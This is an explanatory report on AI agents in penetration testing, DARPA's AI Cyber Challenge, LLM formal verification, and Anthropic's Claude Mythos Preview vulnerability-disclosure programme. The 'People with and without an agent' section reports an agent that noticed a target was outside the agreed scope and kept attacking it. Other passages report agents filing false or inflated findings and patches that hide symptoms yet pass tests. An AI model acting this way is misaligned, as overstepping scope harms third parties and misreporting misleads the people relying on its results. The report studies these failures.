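Security Boulevard's headline *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) combines the cost of one version of ARTEMIS with the ranking of another. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour, but it came seventh and beat only half of the professionals. The mixed version came second and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues gave for a professional, which corresponds to an average American salary of about $125,000 a year.

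The paper's data allow a rough estimate of the cost per valid finding over ten hours:

| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at $60 an hour | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the study's fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

At $60 an hour, the best professional cost $46 per finding, less than the mixed version of ARTEMIS. The agents' figures cover only model use, not the researcher who watched each session or the staff time spent on false reports. The findings also differ in value. Both of the GPT-5 version's critical findings were factory-set passwords on Dell controllers. A company deciding whether to replace a tester would need better numbers, but the cheaper version could clearly pay for itself as an extra check between human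 tests.

### Where the agents did better and worse

ARTEMIS was good at listing flaws systematically. One report from the GPT-5 version covered 14 shared folders that anyone on the network could read. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once. One of the strongest professionals noticed a directory server worth investigating but moved on and never returned to it. ARTEMIS found a server of the same kind, immediately started a sub-agent on it and discovered that it gave out information without a password.

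ARTEMIS's most obvious weakness was false reports. Seven of the 22 reports from its two versions failed review, compared with two of the ten professionals' 71, one of which was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and reported a successful login because it received the HTTP status code for a successful request. The site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

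ARTEMIS missed an important flaw because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows computer through TinyPilot, a device that shows a remote machine's screen on a web page. ARTEMIS couldn't use the page properly, so it looked up known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. Working without a browser helped it with an old Dell controller. Modern browsers would not load the controller's page because its encryption was outdated, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in using a text-based tool that could connect despite the outdated encryption.

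Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It then found each of them in at least one trial, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing these flaws than exploiting them. After finding a flaw, the best professionals tended to use it to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually submitted its report and looked elsewhere. Testers lose some points by moving on this early, but an intruder who did so would rarely reach anything valuable.

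### Limits of the comparison

The comparison covered ten people, one network and one ranked run of each ARTEMIS version, which is too little data for a statistical test. Second and fourth place were 9.4 points apart, less than the 14 points awarded for one default password. A second run of the same agent could easily have finished a few places higher or lower.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. This helped every tester, but probably helped those with noisy scans most. The trial is therefore little evidence of whether ARTEMIS could have worked unnoticed. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since most last one to two weeks. More time might have favoured the human testers, who could have learned more about the network, or ARTEMIS, which could have worked through the nights.

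The researchers were testing their own product, and they designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one participant had worked on this network. It is unclear from the paper whether the ranked runs used that version. If they did, ARTEMIS had an advantage over the other agents. But all of ARTEMIS's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to the most agents could do by late 2026.

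### Nineteen models and 300 servers

A university network can't be reset and attacked thousands of times. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (June 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues gave up some realism for a repeatable test. They built 300 servers in an isolated environment and had 19 models try to break into them.

The researchers started with 30 publicly known flaws in free software, each of which let an outsider run commands on a server running it. For each flaw they built ten servers. Five also ran one service with no known flaw, and five ran three such services, so the agent had to work out which service to attack. A plain scaffold gave the model the server's address, a goal and some standard tools, including Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits. The agent had three tries at each server, each with a limit of about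 40 minutes or 40 steps, and succeeded if it got a working shell on any of them.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, breaking into 69.3% of the servers with one extra service and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. Success rates rose with a model's score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server.

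Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of the failures to the tools, for instance because Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw. Another 42% came from models misusing the tools. Some searched the exploit library for a program's exact version number and found nothing, although searching for the program's name alone would have been enough. Good tools could also make up for missing knowledge. Gemini exploited a flaw published after its training data ended because Metasploit already included an attack for it.

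Every server tested had a serious, unpatched flaw, which is the main reason the 69.3% is not a rate of real-world break-ins. If only 1% of the servers an attacker tries have such a flaw, the same agent would break into about 0.7% of all the servers it tried, or 70 in every 10,000, even with no defenders. That might still satisfy an attacker who doesn't care which organisations are hit.

The rate also counts the best of three tries, so the success rate per try could be anywhere from 23% to 69%. Because each flaw appears on ten servers, the test is closer to a sample of 30 than of 300. Nobody was defending the servers, and the test ended at the first shell, before any theft or lateral movement. But the scaffold was basic and the newest models dated from December 2025, and a determined attacker could have improved on both.

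### People with and without an agent

In the newest direct comparison, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants in pairs by experience and gave each person eight hours to attack a copy of the same test network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work. They also ran the same agent once on its own. They awarded severity points on the ARTEMIS study's scale but gave no points for complexity.

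| | 20 people alone | 20 people with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a flaw on an internal machine | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Tested systems outside the agreed scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The agent alone scored higher than the average person in either group, but it never got past the internet-facing part of the network. It kept working on one website, where it found many flaws, none of which led further into the network. A participant whose agent got stuck on the same site told it to try another site, and from there the agent reached the internal machines. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies that found a related problem: agents lose track of passwords,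 sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

This was one run with one fairly cheap model, so it doesn't show that agents need people to get inside a network. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the two models that beat the AI Security Institute's hardest test, both from OpenAI, compromised a hardened simulated company network on their own.

The highest score, 158, went to a person working without AI. The best score with the agent was 135. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar result in contests on the training platform Hack The Box, where teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges. The agent also seems to have narrowed the range of attacks. Of the 13 people who reached internal machines with its help, 12 got in through the same website. Two people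 working without the agent got in through a network gateway, a route that nobody with the agent managed to use.

The agent cost about 5% of each participant's fee of roughly $150, but it created more work for reviewers. They had to check 411 proposed findings from the people with the agent, compared with 139 from the others, and they rejected about a quarter of the 411. Some reports described a suspected flaw as a complete takeover, and one named the wrong machine.

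The out-of-scope actions are more worrying. Four participants' sessions accounted for 87% of the out-of-scope actions in the group with the agent, but most of the other sessions in that group had some too. In one session the agent suggested testing a network outside the agreed limits, and the participant picked that option from its list. The agent then noticed that the network wasn't in the original scope but continued because it treated the participant's choice as permission. Yu and colleagues recommend that software block connections to forbidden addresses, whatever the agent or its user decides. No agent went out of scope in the ARTEMIS trial, but a researcher watched each session and could stop it.

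## DARPA's contest for systems that find and repair flaws

XBOW and ARTEMIS report flaws but leave the repair to others. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, teams built autonomous systems that had to find flaws in real open-source software, show that the flaws were real and write patches for them. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, had used simplified programs on a purpose-built operating system.

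### Planted flaws and points

Forty-two teams entered the contest. DARPA (2024) reported that their systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the August 2024 semifinal, and seven teams went on to the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had belonged to the winning team, analysed the final in *SoK* using the contest's database and the finalists' code.

For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, the largest of which was Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the answers would not be in language models' training data. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, the systems had 12 hours to search a whole project for flaws. In the other 32, they had six hours to look for flaws in a recent change. Some tasks contained no planted flaw, only whatever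 real ones the project already had. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Linking all findings about the same flaw | up to 7, or as low as −7 if wrong |

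For the first three kinds, a submission at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. The organisers also reduced a team's score on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. A team with half its submissions correct lost 6%, and one with 40% correct lost 13%. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of correct submissions. By this formula, a team that was right only 20% of the time would lose 41%. A system could therefore afford some guesses but not a flood of them.

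### Who won, and at what cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA describes this as patching 68% of the flaws found, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Older accounts give 70 planted flaws, a number DARPA later corrected.

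| Team | Points for finding flaws | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The final scores also include the other kinds of points and the penalties. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

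Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability, so the ranking is a poor measure of how well each team's methods worked. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the leading systems. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a fault in how it submitted patches. In laboratory tests, a single basic technique solved about half of the planted flaws, and a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

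DARPA counted 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The systems patched 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched. Results on these flaws are better evidence of the systems' practical value than results on the planted ones, because nobody had designed the real flaws for the contest.

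DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per successful task, which could be any of the four kinds of submission. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, more than the seven teams could have had without counting repeats. Dividing only the model spending gives about 540, which is more plausible but would mean the $152 excludes cloud computing. Total spending comes to about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that at least one system patched. That is probably too high for a single system, since seven teams were working on the same flaws.

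### From random inputs to a patch

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many independent methods in parallel. It might, for example, have to check a recent change to a Java library that unpacks archives. The library should reject any file name that points outside the destination folder, but after the change it checks the name before decoding it, so a dangerous name can pass in encoded form. A malicious archive could then overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The organisers planted flaws of this kind in Apache Commons Compress, a real library.

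Atlantis begins with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for failures. The fuzzer makes small changes to a sample archive. If an altered archive makes the library run code it hasn't run before, the fuzzer keeps that archive and alters it further. Checks built into the test version of the library raise an alarm when the library does something forbidden. The Atlantis team, which won the contest, planned for about 3,000 processor cores on a six-hour task, according to its own report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

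Fuzzing works badly when an input has to be exactly right. If a flaw appears only after the program reads one particular sequence of eight bytes, a random guess has a 1 in 2^64 chance of triggering it. At 10,000 tests a second, success would take about 58 million years on average. If the program compares one byte at a time, the fuzzer can detect each correct byte and needs only a few thousand guesses. Encoding and compression often hide this progress. In the laboratory, plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

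Other parts of Atlantis therefore analyse the code. They list risky operations, such as writing a file, and trace how an input could reach them. A language model reads the code along these paths and suggests a possible flaw, in this case that the library decodes the name too late. One agent then tries to build an archive that reaches the risky operation, and another adjusts it until it triggers the flaw. Atlantis passes failed attempts to the fuzzers, because an almost correct archive is a good starting point. An alarm during a test run proves that the flaw is real, and Atlantis submits the archive at once.

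Atlantis has eight repair agents of different designs and stops when one of them produces a valid patch. In this example, the patch should make the library decode the name before checking it. Atlantis rebuilds the library, replays the malicious archive and runs the project's own tests, while a language model judges whether the patch addresses the cause. If a check fails, the agent uses the error report to try again. Before submitting the patch, Atlantis tests it against other triggering inputs it has found.

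Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models, which were especially useful when the systems knew which lines of code had changed.

### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

A wrong patch can pass both the replay of the malicious archive and the project's tests. The replay shows only that this archive no longer works, and the tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

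Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving two repair agents the inputs that trigger the planted flaws. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of these patches wrong. A simpler agent taken from Atlantis produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and experts judged 26 wrong. Both agents used models from 2025, so agents with current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

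Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a malformed file sent a program into an endless loop, for example, agents often added a fixed limit on how many times the loop could run. Other patches closed one route to a flaw but not the rest. Some removed the flaw but broke something else. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at edges, and another rewrote links inside archives when it should only have checked them.

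In the contest, about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission, submitted no wrong patches. But it earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's patch points, so it may simply have been more selective about which patches it submitted.

In the laboratory test, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, but reviewing them took a week of expert time. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic (2026) had disclosed by 2 November 2026, it knew of 629 that had been patched.

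### The systems after the contest

The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others did so later. DARPA and ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest, offered another $1.4 million for integrating the technology into important software.

Getting maintainers to adopt the systems has been harder than releasing them. The systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per task, whereas a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that works on one computer. Maintainers also need a common way to connect such systems to their projects, which Zhang and colleagues say the OSS-CRS project has begun to provide.

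By 2026, a general-purpose agent could do some of this work without a specialised system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate the code of a software kit in formal logic, which forced the model to spell out what the code assumed. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for bugs that depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, add that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

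### Proofs in place of tests

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Suppose a program copies n bytes into a 256-byte buffer, but first rejects any input with n > 256. The copy fills positions 0 to n − 1. Since n is at most 256 whenever the copy runs, the last position filled is at most 255, so the program can never write past the end of the buffer. This proof covers every possible input, whereas a fuzzer would have to try each one.

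Real programs need much longer proofs. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Language models are well suited to this work because a proof checker, a small program that verifies every step, rejects their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because it has to try again when the checker rejects its proof. A repair agent has no equally strict way to check its patches.

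In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests. For each test, they restated the expected outcome as a property of the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and a checker called Rocq verified it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

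The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They guarantee that the test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not give the same assurance.

The guarantee holds only within a mathematical model of the computer. The model assumes one thread, a fixed amount of memory, hardware that works correctly and a program that contains all its library code in one file. It also assumes a RISC-V processor, although most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM. Functions that the fuzz tests don't reach may still have flaws, and versions without Claude's fixes may still have the bugs it found.

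Other researchers soon began to narrow the gap with ordinary computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. Such proofs are difficult on x86, where a routine that compares two pieces of text took 316 instructions, compared with 14 in a RISC-V version. The proof assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main part begins.

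A proof can also cover less of a system than its users think. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system whose makers had announced that its core components were formally verified. The verification had established strong properties, but only for certain parts.

A proof that the furniture maker's website never crashes would miss the store credit flaw, because that flaw doesn't cause a crash. To catch it with a proof, somebody would first have to write down that a cancelled order must not leave the customer with credit. Tolmach and Klaus see writing such rules as the new bottleneck, because as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for flaws that violate unwritten rules like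 this one, and the simplest methods worked best.

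## Claude Mythos Preview and the shortage of fixes

The systems in DARPA's contest had to repair flaws as well as find them. Outside the contest, flaws are being found much faster than they are repaired. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and often write working exploits for them. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public, but first gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. By 2 November, Mythos Preview and other Claude models had identified nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of patches for fewer than 2% of them.

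### One agent per file

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the model by putting a program and its source code in a sandbox without internet access. They ran Mythos Preview there inside Claude Code, with a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test its guess. It then either reported a flaw, with an input that triggered it, or said that it had found nothing.

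The researchers gave each agent a different file to keep hundreds of agents from reporting the same flaw. The model first graded every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that handled logins or raw data from the internet got a 5. The agents started with the highest-graded files. A final agent read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

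People chose the programs, built the scaffold and wrote the first instruction. The model then found almost all of the flaws without help, according to Carlini and colleagues. People checked the reports before sending them to the software's makers, and they also helped with some of the harder exploits. For several web browsers, the model built the basic parts of an attack alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious.

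Most of the flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The researchers preferred these partly because an existing tool detects them almost perfectly, so it could serve the same purpose as XBOW's validators. Flaws in a program's logic have no such check, and the team was less sure of those findings.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw, since patched, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It was in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. That code checked where a range of data ended but not where it began. This was usually harmless, but an extreme starting value made the arithmetic overflow, so two conditions that should have been mutually exclusive were both true. The system then tried to write to an invalid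 address and crashed.

Anthropic ran the scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen less serious findings, so the average cost was probably a few hundred dollars per finding.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, was more dangerous. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied part of each request into a space that could be too small, which is the kind of error a formal proof can rule out. An attacker without a password could use the flaw to take complete control of the server. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit after several hours, with no human help beyond the initial request. Another company had exploited the same flaw with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but only with human guidance.

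### Writing exploits

The two models differed most in their ability to write exploits. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) cite this ability in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* as one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview.

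Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them. When it started with an ordinary account on the machine, however, it gained administrator access in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

The model could also write exploits for flaws that other people had found. Carlini and colleagues gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for these succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Some of these flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, though the researchers doubt that this explains the results. Such work used to take a skilled person days or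 weeks per flaw, which gave users some time to install a patch before attackers worked out what it fixed.

### Doubts about novelty and severity

The flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD were new, so the model can't have memorised them. Carlini and colleagues concede that its exploits combine well-known techniques, but say that most human attackers don't invent new ones either. Whether an exploit is original makes little difference to a defender if it works.

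The doubts about severity are more serious. As of April, Anthropic's contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. A larger check, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was less favourable. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62% of those assessed) as high or critical.

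Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, gave even lower ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for the flaws where Anthropic had published both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. The maintainers had rated only some of the flaws, but they know how people use their software, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to accepting their judgment in most disputes.

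Outside testers still found the model very capable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. XBOW's results, described earlier, were more mixed.

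### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected other companies to develop similar models soon, and wanted the makers of important software to fix it before then. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, according to Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026). About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding roughly 150 more.

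By late May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet services company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, because partners often fix their own products without announcing who found the flaw.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. It publishes running totals for this work, which Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* is the only part of the programme that outsiders can measure. Outsiders can therefore learn little from these totals about how well Microsoft or Cisco used their early access.

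### From a finding to an installed patch

Suppose the furniture maker's remote-login software is open source, and Mythos Preview finds the flaw first. The finding starts as a candidate. One of six outside security firms has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report.

Anthropic or the firm then sends the report privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret for a fixed period, traditionally 90 days, while the maintainers prepare a patch, and then publishes the flaw. The secrecy protects users, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. A model can draft the patch, but somebody still has to review it, because wrong patches often passed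 their tests in DARPA's contest.

Finally, the furniture maker has to install the new version, which in the earlier example it had failed to do for eight months. Anthropic doesn't measure this stage, so its count of patches may include fixes that few users have installed.

Anthropic gave these totals for open-source software on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
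| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those, but Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

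Reporting was also a bottleneck. After review, Anthropic reported less than a third of the confirmed flaws. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

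The backlog has grown on the maintainers' side too. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 23 weeks, it reported about 150 more flaws a week and learned of about 23 more patches a week. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, since some of the direct reports are false alarms and Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. The share of reported flaws with a known patch also doubled, from 6% to 12%.

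Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, and they did not have to persuade volunteer maintainers to do the work. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. The shortage of fixes is therefore worst in open-source software, which many of these companies also build into their products.

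### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

Critics have mostly worked from Anthropic's public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can compute their hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding was important.

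VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed among the ledger's 7,349 entries. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic had yet to report 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the first three groups as validated vulnerabilities. That description is too generous to Anthropic, because no outside firm had checked most of the reports.

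VulnCheck's most striking claim, that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes, is less reliable. The ledger does show those figures, but Anthropic's separate count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. According to Cornelißen, the numbers differ because the patch count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Even so, 208 patches is small next to nearly 12,000 new findings, which supports VulnCheck's main point.

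VulnCheck also misread the rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600. It took the rise as confirmation of its warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The rise shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice and reported many of them twice, a failure of quality control that wasted maintainers' time, rather than that outsiders had found them first. Garrity had found better evidence for the warning in September, when 18 of the flaws whose details Anthropic had published turned out to have been patched before Anthropic reported them.

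Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before publication. In May it had given three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still well within the 90 days, some patches went uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was much weaker by November, at least for flaws reported in the spring and early summer.

### What maintainers received

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had too little time for the reports they were getting, and some asked it to slow down. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up, without human review. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by leaving maintainers to check the findings. The *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with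 verified reports of serious flaws.

This can involve a lot of checking, as it did for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours with colleagues on five findings that Mythos Preview had presented as confirmed. One was a real vulnerability, of low severity. The project later received 45 more reports from Anthropic and had published 34 of them by early November. Of those, it had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be real but of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment.

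Three quarters of the reports that curl had settled were wrong, compared with about 6% of those that Anthropic's outside firms had reviewed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because curl is a single project and may have had few serious flaws left to find. But curl's figure better shows what maintainers face when nobody has filtered the reports first. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can read these reports too, but the maintainers no longer have to handle each one in secret.

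Anthropic argues that reports from language models have improved greatly. Models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of their ability to find vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Garrity also calls AI a valuable tool for finding flaws, but he objects that the work of sorting the findings has fallen on the people Glasswing promised to help.

### Shorter deadlines

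An unpatched flaw is more dangerous if other people are likely to find it too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) reported that rediscovery was becoming more common as models improved. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the company will cut its disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others.

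The earlier formula for repeated attempts applies here. If someone else has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw in any month, the chance over three months is about 14%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to about 49%. These percentages are only examples, since Anthropic hasn't published a rate of rediscovery.

A shorter deadline helps only if the patch arrives in time. If it doesn't, users learn about the flaw, but so do attackers, who can still exploit it. Anthropic may therefore grant 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress, and it will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. It will also include a patch or a temporary remedy with its reports where possible. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

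Anthropic had trouble keeping to the old 90-day deadline. In June, VulnCheck noted that 168 findings would reach 90 days within a month, and called this the real test of the ledger. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had still not published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days.

### What the counts say about danger

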